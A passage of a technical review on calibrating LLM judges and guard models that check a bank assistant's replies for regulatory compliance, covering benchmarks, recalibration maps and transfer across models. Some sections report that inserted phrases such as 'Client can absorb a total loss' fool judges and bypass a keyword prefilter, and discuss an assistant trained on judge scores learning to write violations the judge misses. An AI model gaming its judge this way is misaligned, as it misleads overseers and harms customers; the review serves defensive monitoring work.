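Guards work from a general idea of harm, which wouldn't include naming an index fund. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) comes much closer to the bank's problem. Its benchmark, Principle-Bench, has 168 invented promotions for cryptoassets, and the judge decides whether each complies with one of two FCA principles. One requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and the other, part of the Consumer Duty, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The set contains 100 original scenarios, 30 paraphrases, 10 cases near the threshold and 28 cases to which Sarkar had a model add phrases that point towards the opposite verdict. The main judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which received the principle and a set of example phrases with each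 promotion.

On the original scenarios, the judge was right 96% of the time about fairness and 74% of the time about good outcomes. Its raw ECE was between 0.22 and 0.27 because its confidences were close to the extremes. A recalibration map fitted on 20 scenarios reduced the ECE to 0.04 for fairness and 0.10 for good outcomes. These figures are rough because there were only about 40 test scenarios per principle. The judge's AUROC on good outcomes was 0.98, so it ranked the promotions almost perfectly even though it got about a quarter of the verdicts wrong. This suggests that most of its mistakes came from a badly placed cut-off, which a bank could move.

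The inserted phrases reduced accuracy more. When statements such as "Client can absorb a total loss" were added to promotions that were still non-compliant in substance, accuracy on good outcomes fell from 0.74 to 0.27, while accuracy on fairness stayed at 0.92. Sarkar suggests that fairness was harder to fake because its positive examples are general claims, such as that a promotion presents a fair picture, whereas the good outcomes principle can appear to be met by a short factual assertion. A bank's assistant could accidentally produce the same effect by adding "this is suitable for your circumstances" after naming fund X.

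The reliability of the 0.27 depends on the labels. Sarkar told gpt-oss-120b which verdict each scenario should deserve and used that verdict as the true label. Sarkar had fixed the assessment criteria in advance, but no outside annotator checked the results, and the model that wrote the scenarios was also the main judge. The labels are also open to dispute. A client's ability to absorb a loss is relevant to whether the client gets a good outcome, and a judge that sees only the promotion has some reason to give the statement weight. A compliance officer might want evidence for the statement, or might agree with the judge.

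Sarkar ran a second judge, Kimi K2.6, from another developer. On the altered good-outcomes scenarios, the two judges agreed only slightly more than chance would produce (a Cohen's kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Sarkar concludes that the weakness lies in the model, not the benchmark. But the judges' kappa was only 0.49 even on the original good-outcomes scenarios, and their disagreement doesn't show which of them a regulator would support.

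The samples are also small. The 28 altered scenarios cover two principles, so an accuracy of 0.27 probably means about four correct out of fifteen, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.52. Sarkar's interval for the original scenarios is 0.62 to 0.87. The drop in accuracy is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

Sarkar also tried a lightweight keyword matcher that passed a case to the language model only when the matcher's score was between 0.4 and 0.6. This combination got every verdict wrong on the altered fairness scenarios. The inserted phrases pushed the matcher's score outside the band, so those cases never reached the more accurate language model. Any review band has this weakness if the text under review can influence the score.

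### Hard questions and easy ones

Much of the evidence on judges' confidence comes from tests that don't involve a rule. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The researchers measured written confidence, agreement over ten runs and token probabilities, and found that most models were overconfident. The table below shows some of the results for written confidence. Its last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals a judge's average confidence if the judge is overconfident at every confidence level.

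| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74% | 95% |

Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o apparently had the same average confidence, although one was right far more often. The difference in their ECE is almost entirely a difference in accuracy. (Picking at random would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 20% suggests that the scoring also penalised something else, perhaps a judge that changed its choice when the two answers swapped places. If so, the scoring added to the measured overconfidence.)

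The same judge can be well calibrated on easy cases and badly calibrated on hard ones. Radharapu and colleagues tested a small Llama model trained for judging, and its written confidence had an ECE of 26.3% on JudgeBench but 0.7% on RewardBench, an easier set of answer pairs. A judge that always writes a high number is well calibrated on any test where it is nearly always right. If the bank tested its judge only on obvious violations, such as "put your savings in fund X today", it would get a similarly low ECE but learn little about how the judge handles less obvious cases like the index fund sentence.

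Most of the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than they would have had by guessing at random and reporting suitably low confidence.

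### Written confidence against token probability

Token probabilities and written confidence come from different steps in producing a verdict. A token probability is the probability the model assigns to the verdict word, given all the preceding text, including the instructions. A written confidence is itself generated text, so it also depends on which numbers the model tends to write in that context. Changing the prompt can affect one without affecting the other.

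Studies disagree about whether written confidence or token probabilities work better. Hu recorded both signals for the same verdicts and found written confidence better calibrated for every general-purpose model. In the JudgeBench study, GPT-4o's ECE was lower for written confidence (39% against 45%), but Mistral-Nemo's was lower for token probabilities (65% against 74%). Hsiao compared judges' scores with expert ratings of summaries and found that written confidence had overtaken a token-probability method on OpenAI's GPT-5 models, mainly because it held up better on subjective criteria. However, the two methods differed in their prompts as well as their signals. Hsiao's prompt for written confidence warned the judge that it had been overconfident before and asked it to argue for both answers, while the token-probability prompt did neither and used a rating scale.

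In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how much the prompt affects an answer's token probability. Using five open models and four sets of short factual questions, they kept each answer, its written confidence and its label fixed, and calculated the answer's token probability after different prompts. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for written confidence. The average token probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so a cut-off chosen under one prompt would not have worked under the other. The difference in ECE between the two signals shifted by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the original difference of 0.304, and the shift reversed which signal was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the shift came from the wording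 of the instruction.

A compliance judge picks from a fixed list of verdicts, so its task is closer to a multiple-choice question than to a free answer. When Kim and Kang repeated the test in multiple-choice form, the shift in ECE was 0.057 or less for four of the five models, and the ranking by AUROC never reversed. For the fifth model, the shift was 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other. The problem is probably smaller for judges, but the bank cannot assume that its judge is free of it.

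Calibration results on guard benchmarks also vary between studies. WildGuard's ECE on ToxicChat, a dataset of real user prompts, is 19.8% in Liu and colleagues' results and 8.0% in Lek and colleagues'. The difference must come from details such as the instruction template, the data version or how each team calculated the score. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) warns against relying on one good result, having found that methods with good calibration or ranking often gave different confidences when the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning. Kim and Kang recommend setting any threshold with the exact prompt that the system will use.

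### Why written numbers cluster

Language models write some numbers far more often than others. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label film reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Over the whole dataset, the model used eight confidence values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95. They saw the same pattern on three other datasets and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

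This leaves an operator with few usable cut-offs. Merdjanovska and colleagues set aside the least confident 23.6% of reviews and got 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, they had to move to the next cut-off, which set aside 39.7%.

The bank could face a worse version of this. Its review band starts at a violation probability of 0.056. A verdict of "compliant, 95" means a probability of 0.05, just below the band, while "compliant, 90" means 0.10, inside it. Suppose half of all replies get "compliant, 95" and 7% of that half are actually violations. The bank should then review every reply with that verdict, because it can't use the judge's scores to pick out the riskier ones.

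Merdjanovska and colleagues' remedy uses the probabilities behind the written digits. When a model writes "95", it also gave some probability to other digits in each position. They replace each digit with its expected value:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

Suppose the bank's judge writes "95", having given the tens digit a probability of 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 8, and the units digit 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0. The weighted confidence is 10 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8) + 0.8 × 5 = 91. A second reply of "95" with almost no probability on 8 would stay close to 95, so the bank could tell the two apart. The formula is an approximation because the probabilities for the units digit depend on the tens digit before it, and an API reports them only for the tens digit the model actually wrote.

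On the film reviews, weighting increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630, and reaching 98% accuracy then required setting aside 28.1% of cases instead of 39.7%. Averaged over the four datasets, weighting slightly improved the ordering of cases (AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670) and left the ECE almost unchanged, at 0.234 instead of 0.235. The method therefore allows finer cut-offs, but an operator still has to correct the probabilities. It also cannot be used with models whose vendors withhold token probabilities.

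Clustered scores can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of cases set aside and measure the area under the curve. If a method has only a few distinct scores, the curve has only a few real points, and joining them with straight lines counts cut-offs that the method doesn't have. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that agreement over four runs ranked best of five methods when they joined the points with straight lines and worst when they used steps.

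Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidences that a model actually writes, so it is less able to improve them when the model nearly always writes the same few. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore proposes fine-tuning the model on example confidences before reinforcement learning, to change which numbers it tends to write.

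### Probes

Radharapu and colleagues trained probes that read a judge's internal activations instead of its written numbers. They used about 23,000 pairs of answers, some labelled by which answer was correct and others by which one people preferred. On held-out pairs from the correctness data, a probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had an ECE of 2.5%, compared with 13.1% for the judge's written confidence and about 20% for agreement over ten runs. The judges had to express their uncertainty in words before giving a verdict, so the probes could also draw on that.

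The probe kept its advantage on one of two other benchmarks. On JudgeBench, which the probes had not seen in training, the same judge's ECE was 7.7% with the probe and 14.5% with written confidence. On the easier RewardBench, written confidence did better, with an ECE of 4.5% against 6.7% for the probe. The gap was much larger for the small Llama judge that did so well on RewardBench, at 0.7% for written confidence and 19.0% for the probe. The probes' estimates were cautious, and too low for a benchmark where the judges were nearly always right.

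Radharapu and colleagues argue that this caution suits fields such as law and finance, where false positives are expensive. Their argument partly holds for the bank. Overconfidence in a compliant verdict can let through a violation, which costs the bank far more than the unnecessary review that underconfidence causes. But if the probe is so cautious that most harmless replies fall inside the review band, the officers will run out of time.

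### From these benchmarks to the bank's rule

Principle-Bench is the only one of these benchmarks in which the judge decides whether a text complies with a written financial principle. The guard benchmarks also test compliance, but with broad safety policies that the guards learned in training or received in a standard instruction. JudgeBench and the questions from Kim and Kang test whether an answer is correct, while the data from Radharapu and colleagues mix correctness with preference. In the correctness tests, one answer is always right, so they have no equivalent of a case that a rule leaves open.

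The findings about how models produce numbers are the most likely to carry over to other tasks. A model that writes "95" for most film reviews will probably write it for most bank replies, and token probabilities depend on the prompt whatever the question is. ECE values and the ranking of the methods are much less likely to carry over, since both changed with the difficulty of the cases even with the same judge.

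The bank therefore needs labelled replies of its own, and more of them than these benchmarks might suggest. Whether officers should read replies scored "compliant, 95" depends on whether about 5% or 7% of them are violations. To estimate that rate with a standard error of one percentage point, the bank would need almost 500 labelled replies with that one score, nearly three times the number of cases in Principle-Bench.

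## Tests of whether a corrected confidence carries over to new generators and settings

Suppose the bank has labelled several hundred of its assistant's replies and used the labels to correct the judge's scores. The correction fits one judge applying one rule to one assistant's replies. When the bank eventually replaces the assistant, rewords the rule or moves to a new version of the judge, the corrected scores may no longer match the real violation rates.

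### Recalibration maps

Temperature scaling is the simplest recalibration map. It turns the violation probability s into log-odds, divides them by a number T, and turns the result back into a probability:

$$g(s) = \sigma\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right), \qquad \text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The bank picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on its labelled replies. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With T = 2.12, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.80, because its log-odds shrink from 2.94 to 1.39. A score of 0.60 becomes 0.55. The judge in the earlier example of 1,000 verdicts needed the same two corrections.

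Temperature scaling treats the two verdicts alike, so with the same T a score of 0.05 becomes 0.20. Platt scaling adds a shift, b, which lets the correction differ between them:

$$g(s) = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(s) + b\big)$$

With a = 0.72 and b = −0.80, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.79, while 0.05 stays at about 0.05. This correction would suit a judge whose scores are too high when it reports a violation but reliable when it clears a reply.

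Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It looks for the non-decreasing function that comes closest to the labels, where y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_{g \text{ non-decreasing}} \sum_i \big(y_i - g(s_i)\big)^2$$

Suppose the bank labels 20 replies at each of three scores and finds 12 violations at 0.85, 16 at 0.90 and 14 at 0.95. The violation rate drops between 0.90 and 0.95, but the fitted function can't decrease, so the method pools the 40 replies at those two scores and maps both scores to 30/40 = 0.75.

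Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive a are strictly increasing, so of any two replies, the one with the higher raw score also has the higher corrected score. AUROC therefore stays exactly the same. If the officers read the 100 replies with the highest scores, they will read the same 100 after the correction. It also follows that a good AUROC on a new assistant's replies is no evidence that the old map still works there. (Isotonic regression can lower the AUROC a little by creating ties, as it did between 0.90 and 0.95.)

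Contextual calibration needs no labelled cases. The operator gives the judge an input with no content, such as "N/A", and reads off its verdict probabilities. The operator then divides the probabilities for each real case by these and rescales them to add up to 1. If the judge gives "N/A" a violation probability of 0.25, a reply at 0.95 becomes

$$\frac{0.95/0.25}{0.95/0.25 + 0.05/0.75} = 0.98$$

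This correction removes a lean towards one verdict, but it can't detect overconfidence, and here it raises an already high score. Liu and colleagues tested it on guard models. On users' prompts, it lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards, by at most 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard had rated a single blank space 99.5% safe, and dividing by the probabilities it gave that blank space turns a violation probability of 0.05 into 0.91. On chatbots' responses, the method worsened calibration for seven of the nine guards.

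### One guard, several generators

In the same 2024 study, Liu and colleagues took a set of responses to jailbreak prompts, which people design to get past a model's safety training, and split it by the model that wrote each response. Llama Guard, Meta's first guard model, had an ECE of 10.5% on the 69 responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on the 45 from Solar. Small samples inflate ECE, but probably not enough to explain a gap of 39 points.

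Part of the gap may come from how often each generator wrote harmful responses. On a related set, Llama Guard missed 47% of the harmful responses and flagged only 13% of the harmless ones, so it would make more mistakes on a generator that wrote harmful responses more often. All nine guards had an ECE of zero on responses from GPT-4, whose clear refusals were easy to classify. The researchers suggest that training a guard on responses from many models helps it generalise. WildGuard was trained this way, but its ECE still ranged from 9.2% on Qwen's responses to 37.3% on Koala's.

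Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, explain how a map from judge scores to corrected scores can fail on a new generator even when the questions stay the same. The new generator may write longer or more flattering replies, and if the judge favours that style, the same score will stand for worse replies than before. They fitted a map on one generator's answers, then used a small labelled sample from each of four others to test whether the average difference between the true label and the corrected score was zero. Three generators passed. The fourth, which they had set up to be unhelpful, failed badly, with corrected scores 0.31 too high on average. The "true" labels came from GPT-5, so the test measured agreement with a stronger model, not with people.

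The bank could run the same check on a new assistant. If the corrected scores of 100 randomly chosen replies average 0.05, about five of those replies should be violations. Passing doesn't prove much about individual scores, since a map that makes some scores too high and others too low can still be right on average. With more labels, the bank could repeat the check within bands of scores.

### 1,176 transfers between tasks

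Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, ran the largest of these tests. Two small language models answered 40 questions in each of eight domains, including mathematics, reading comprehension, summarisation and code. A judge saw the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and rated the answer's correctness from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a map on one domain (the source) and applied it to another (the target), which gave 56 ordered pairs of domains. Thirteen judges scored the first model's answers and eight of them also scored the second's, making 21 combinations of judge and model and 1,176 transfers in total.

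The main results cover the eight primary judges on the first generator's answers. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the map gave a worse Brier score than the raw scores.

| Map | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Platt, fitted on the source | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Isotonic, fitted on the source | −0.078 | 0.33 |
| Temperature, fitted on the source | −0.147 | 0.13 |
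| Temperature, fitted on all domains except the target | −0.163 | 0.17 |
| Platt, fitted on 16 target labels | −0.136 | 0.12 |
| Temperature, fitted on 16 target labels | −0.171 | 0.09 |

The abstract compares 0.09 for temperature scaling on 16 target labels with 0.34 for Platt scaling carried over from the source, so both the scaling method and the source of the labels differ. A temperature carried over from the source did harm in only 13% of transfers, and its confidence interval overlaps heavily with the one for 16 target labels. Target labels made a much clearer difference to Platt scaling, probably because its intercept b reflects the share of correct answers in the source, which may be quite different in the target. In a fifth of the source fits, the slope a was almost zero, so Platt scaling gave nearly every answer the same probability.

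Even the best map left the scores badly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.254, compared with 0.393 for the raw scores. A better Brier score didn't always lead to better decisions. The researchers set up a rule that accepted an answer at a confidence of 0.5 or more and otherwise abstained, with a penalty of 0.5 for each abstention. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains pushed many scores below 0.5. This cut coverage from 0.74 to 0.37 and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728.

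The accuracy gap, which is the difference between two domains in the share of correct answers, was a weak predictor of how the Brier score changed after Platt scaling. For the bank, this gap would be the difference in violation rates between the old assistant and the new one. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it was 0.09 on the second generator.

The gap can mislead. Suppose half of the old assistant's replies score 0.25 and half score 0.75, and the violation rates match the scores. The new assistant's scores are distributed the same way, but 75% of its replies scored 0.25 are violations, as are 25% of those scored 0.75. Half of all replies are violations in both cases, so the gap is zero, yet every score is now wrong by 0.5. In the study, how badly the raw scores did on the 16 labelled target cases was a better predictor for both generators. Afrin and Shihab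 also derived a statistical test that can prove a map has failed, but it detected only 13% of the failing maps with 1,024 labels.

The judges assessed whether answers were correct, given a reference answer, which is easier to define than compliance with a rule. Twelve of the 13 judges had nine billion parameters or fewer. For the four largest of those twelve, which had better raw scores, a Platt map from another domain made the scores worse in 55% of transfers. The only frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the best raw scores. A Platt map from another domain worsened its Brier score by 0.052 on average, while one fitted on 16 target labels improved it by the same amount and never made it worse. This result comes from only one judge and 56 transfers, but it makes sense that a correction from another domain can do more harm when a judge's raw scores are already good.

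Evidence from guard models also suggests that confidence estimates are less well calibrated on new data. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that predict whether a guard's verdict is right, using 13 datasets held out from their training. The best combination of predictor and guard still had an average ECE of 0.206.

### Why unlabelled replies are not enough

A new assistant can produce thousands of replies in a day, and the judge can score them all for very little money. But Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee to correct the scores if the bank has only these replies and their scores.

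Suppose the new assistant always writes the same sentence, so all its replies get the same score. In one case, a quarter of the replies are violations, and in another, three quarters are. The bank sees the same text and scores in both cases, so any method it uses must return the same corrected probability, q. Any q is at least 0.25 away from either 0.25 or 0.75, so the correction is off by at least that much in at least one case. The cases could differ in something the text doesn't contain, such as earlier messages that change what a reply means or the way compliance officers read the rule.

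The proof rules out guarantees that hold without any assumptions. One common assumption is that a given reply is as likely to be a violation as before, and only the mix of replies has changed. The bank could then reuse its old labels, giving more weight to old replies that resemble the new ones. In a simulation designed to need this weighting, the weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about the same score as with the exact ratios. It changed nothing in the real transfers, where hardly any old cases resembled the new ones. A simple text classifier could tell questions from the different domains apart almost perfectly. Two versions of the bank's assistant would probably overlap more than mathematics and summarisation do. But if the bank starts to offer mortgages, its old labelled replies about savings will be of little use.

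### Changes in the base rate, the rule and the judge

A calibration map can become inaccurate for reasons other than new kinds of cases. *UniGuard* (2026), a study of guards on unfamiliar input, separates new subject matter from new formats and new user-defined policies, because a model can handle one and fail on another. For a compliance judge, separating changes in the base rate of violations from changes in the judge itself is also useful.

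A change in the base rate of violations changes what a score means, even if the judge treats violations and compliant replies as before. Suppose it flags 90% of violations and 30% of compliant replies, the rates held fixed in a simulation of such changes in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Then 75% of its flags are right when half of the replies are violations, but only 14% are right when 5% of the replies are violations. A formula can correct for this if only the base rate has changed. Afrin and Shihab tried a version that estimates the new base rate from unlabelled scores. It helped in simulations where nothing else had changed, but it did harm in 49% of the real transfers, and in 59% with the second generator.

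Unlike other changes, a change to the rule can change the right answer. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges records of what software agents had done and varied the safety policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as expected. But rewrites that three annotators had certified as equivalent also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes from repeating the same prompt. Moving the exceptions into a separate section at the front was the most disruptive rewrite for three of the four judges. Those judges were small, cheap models, and GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model, showed no excess changes after equivalent rewrites.

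If the bank rewords its rule without changing its meaning, its old labels remain correct, but the judge's scores may change. The old label on the index fund sentence may be wrong, however, if the bank amends the rule so that naming a fund counts as recommending it. A calibration map fitted to that label would then repeat the error.

Updating the judge model can change its scores even though the correct labels stay the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open models as reviewers of machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 differed from Qwen 3.5 mainly in being more lenient, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 ranked the proposals differently from Gemma 3, giving lower scores to weak proposals and higher scores to strong ones. The updated Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments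 were still specific to each proposal. Applying an increasing function to the scores can correct Qwen's shift, but not Gemma's changed ranking or Mistral's identical scores.

The Mistral judge partly recovered when the researchers reworded the prompt, and it still told good code from bad in a separate test, so the failure was specific to one model, one prompt and one kind of text. The researchers therefore propose testing each new version on a fixed set of labelled cases before using it, which takes about 200 calls in all. They set the pass marks after seeing some of their data, then tried the procedure on the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On the 48 labelled proposals, GPT-5.5 was stricter and needed recalibrating. On a larger set, the two versions disagreed on whether a proposal passed the cut-off in 33% of cases, and a map fitted on the 48 proposals reduced this to 19%.

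A judge behind an API can also change without the bank knowing. To detect this, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, has the current judge repeatedly re-score a fixed set of human-labelled cases. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed. When Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method identified a changed judge in all 60 runs. The method uses a statistical test designed for continuous checking. An ordinary 5% significance test, repeated whenever a new score arrived, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

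### Training a model against its judge

The bank might also train its assistant on the judge's scores, rewarding replies that score as compliant. This training may teach the assistant to write violations that the judge misses, and a calibration map fitted beforehand could become steadily less accurate.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a November 2026 study by the company FuturixAI, Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether a corrected confidence carries over in mathematics, where answers can be checked against a key. Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter model with an added component that outputs a probability for each option without writing text. They fitted a Platt map on 1,024 answers from four other models, froze it, and used the corrected probability that an answer was right as the reward for training a small Qwen model.

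Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the company's judge had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074. An ordinary judge built on the same model, with its own Platt map and confidence taken from token probabilities, had an ECE of 0.141 in its own training run. The company's judge understated the share of correct answers by 0.04 to 0.06 throughout, and the gap didn't widen. The judge's scores should have risen above the true accuracy if the small model had been learning to fool it.

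The map held up less well when the researchers trained only on problems that the small model usually failed. The judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. It still ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89. The researchers had fitted the map on answers of mixed difficulty, and it didn't suit a set with so few correct ones. This is a concern for a compliance judge, which also looks for something rare, though it looks for violations rather than correct answers.

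They also tried the mathematics map on four other kinds of task without training a model on them. On all four, it lowered the ECE of the company's judge and raised that of the ordinary judge. On instruction following, the task closest to checking a rule, the ECE of the company's judge fell from 0.086 to 0.075, while the ordinary judge's rose from 0.199 to 0.300. Whether a map carries over therefore depends on both the judge and the change in setting. On code, where the company's judge was still overconfident, refitting the map with 100 code labels reduced the judge's ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

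The evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one training run per reward, on mathematics, by the company that built the judge. A hundred steps is also a short time for training to expose a judge's weaknesses, and longer training or a task with no answer key might give a different result.

### What to relabel, and when

Labeling replies takes much more work than rerunning the judge on old ones. For each change, the bank should therefore check whether its old labels are still correct and whether the old replies still resemble what the assistant writes.

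| What changed | What the bank needs to do |
|---|---|
| The judge's version or its prompt | Run the judge again on the labelled replies and refit the map |
| The rule's wording, with the same meaning | The same |
| The rule's meaning | Relabel old replies that the change could affect, then run the judge again and refit |
| The assistant, or what customers ask about | Label a random sample of new replies and refit |
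| The violation rate | Label a random sample to find the new rate and check that nothing else has changed |
| The assistant, through training on the judge's scores | Label fresh samples during training and before release |

The bank can do most of this before a change takes effect, because it decides when to amend its rule and can have a new assistant answer stored customer questions before launch. It can detect an unannounced change to the judge or a shift in what customers ask only afterwards, so it also needs to run a fixed labelled set through the judge on a schedule and regularly take a random sample of current replies, including those the judge cleared.

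In the transfer study, 16 labels were enough to improve the very overconfident judges. Liu and colleagues used 100. Llama Guard 3's ECE on responses was 11.1% before correction. It fell to 8.6% with a temperature fitted on 100 examples from the same source as the test, but rose to 13.0% with one fitted on a different dataset. Even 100 labels aren't enough for the bank to find exactly where review should start, which can take almost 500 labelled replies at a single score.

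## Controlled comparisons of judging with and without prior reasoning

The bank can let its judge write reasoning before the verdict or make it answer straight away. Reasoning often makes verdicts more accurate, but it also changes what the probability of the verdict word means.

### One chain or many

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same judge can reason about the same reply in different ways. One chain of reasoning may dwell on the named fund and conclude that the index fund sentence is a violation. Another may dwell on the lack of any instruction to buy and conclude the opposite. The probability of the verdict word depends on the chain that comes before it. To get the judge's overall probability for a case x, we have to average over all the chains r that the judge might have written:

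$$P(\text{violation} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{violation} \mid x, r)$$

Suppose the judge writes ten chains of reasoning about the sentence, and six end with a violation probability of 0.99 and four with 0.01. The average is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598, but a bank that runs the judge once will get either 0.99 or 0.01, neither of which is close to that average.

Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 replies like this one. About 600 are violations, and the direction a chain takes is unrelated to whether the reply is a violation. On a single reading each, about 400 of the replies receive a violation probability of 0.01. The bank lets those through expecting four violations, but about 240 of them are violations. A recalibration map can't pick out these violations, because many clearly compliant replies also score 0.01.

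Averaging several chains would help. When every chain ends close to 0 or 1, the average nearly equals the share of runs that end in "violation", which is the repeated-run confidence described earlier. But ten runs are a small sample. If one chain in ten would conclude "violation", the average over many chains is about 0.11, which is inside the bank's review band, but ten chains will all conclude "compliant" 35% of the time.

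When a model gives a verdict without reasoning first, the probability of the verdict word is yet another number. Any uncertainty can appear only in that word's probability, so middling values are more common than after reasoning. But this probability comes from less computation and may not equal the average over reasoning chains.

### Verdict words that copy the reasoning

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) had three small Qwen3 models write 64 reasoning chains for each prompt in a set from OpenAI's moderation dataset. Depending on the model, between 95% and 99.8% of the chains ended in a verdict with a probability above 0.99, but the models were right on only 74% to 82% of the test prompts.

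The researchers then kept the prompt but replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning it had written for a different prompt, which had led to the opposite verdict. The verdict flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new verdict also had a probability close to 1. So the verdict word mostly matches the conclusion of the text before it, even when that text is about something else.

Yaldiz and colleagues also found that models trained to answer directly had an ECE of 4% to 5%, compared with 11% to 12% for models trained to reason first. The two groups had different training methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Changing the reasoning training to push the verdict probabilities towards an even split whenever the verdict is wrong lowered the reasoning models' ECE to between 7% and 9%, at about the same accuracy.

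Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied models that answer questions about images. They measured how well the probability of a model's answer separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. The score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. When they blanked out every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recalculated the probability, the score rose to 0.475. Blanking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210, so most of the drop came from the reasoning having already stated the answer.

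Welch and colleagues also ran each question ten times and used the share of runs that agreed on an answer as a measure of confidence. On visual maths problems, reasoning raised the ranking score of this measure from 0.345 to 0.684 but lowered that of the answer's probability from 0.432 to 0.219. The score for agreement improved on three of the four datasets. The exception was recognising pet breeds, where reasoning also made the answers slightly less accurate. These results are good support for averaging over chains of reasoning, but the study did not test judgements about whether a rule was broken.

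### Recall at a 1% false alarm rate

The most direct evidence on judges comes from *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025). It tested judges on safety detection (whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's response is unsafe) and hallucination detection (whether an answer is faithful to a reference text). Each judge ruled on the same cases once with reasoning before the verdict and once without, and the researchers took the rescaled token probability of the verdict word both times. For models that reason by default, they switched reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning block.

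The table gives average results for safety detection. The last column averages each case's two scores with equal weight.

| Judge | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with | Recall at 1% false alarms without | Recall with | Recall, scores averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 54.5% | 65.8% | 21.7% | 3.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 8B | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% | 31.9% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | about 77% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% | not given |
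| Qwen 7B | 78.6% | 78.9% | 33.5% | 21.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 79.4% | 81.9% | 32.6% | 30.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% | 33.0% |

Reasoning raised accuracy for five of the six judges but lowered recall for all six. The fine-tuned judge's results show how both can happen. With reasoning and a cut-off of 0.5, it caught 76.9% of unsafe content and raised false alarms on 15.3% of safe content. Reducing false alarms to 1% of safe content requires a cut-off above nearly all of the false alarms' scores. Many of those scores are almost 1, so the higher cut-off also excludes most of the real violations. Without reasoning, the judge's mistakes more often scored between 0.3 and 0.7, where a stricter cut-off can remove them while missing fewer real violations.

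AUROC barely reflects the problem. When Qwen 32B reasoned first, its recall at the strict limit fell by a third, but its AUROC only changed from 0.879 to 0.882.

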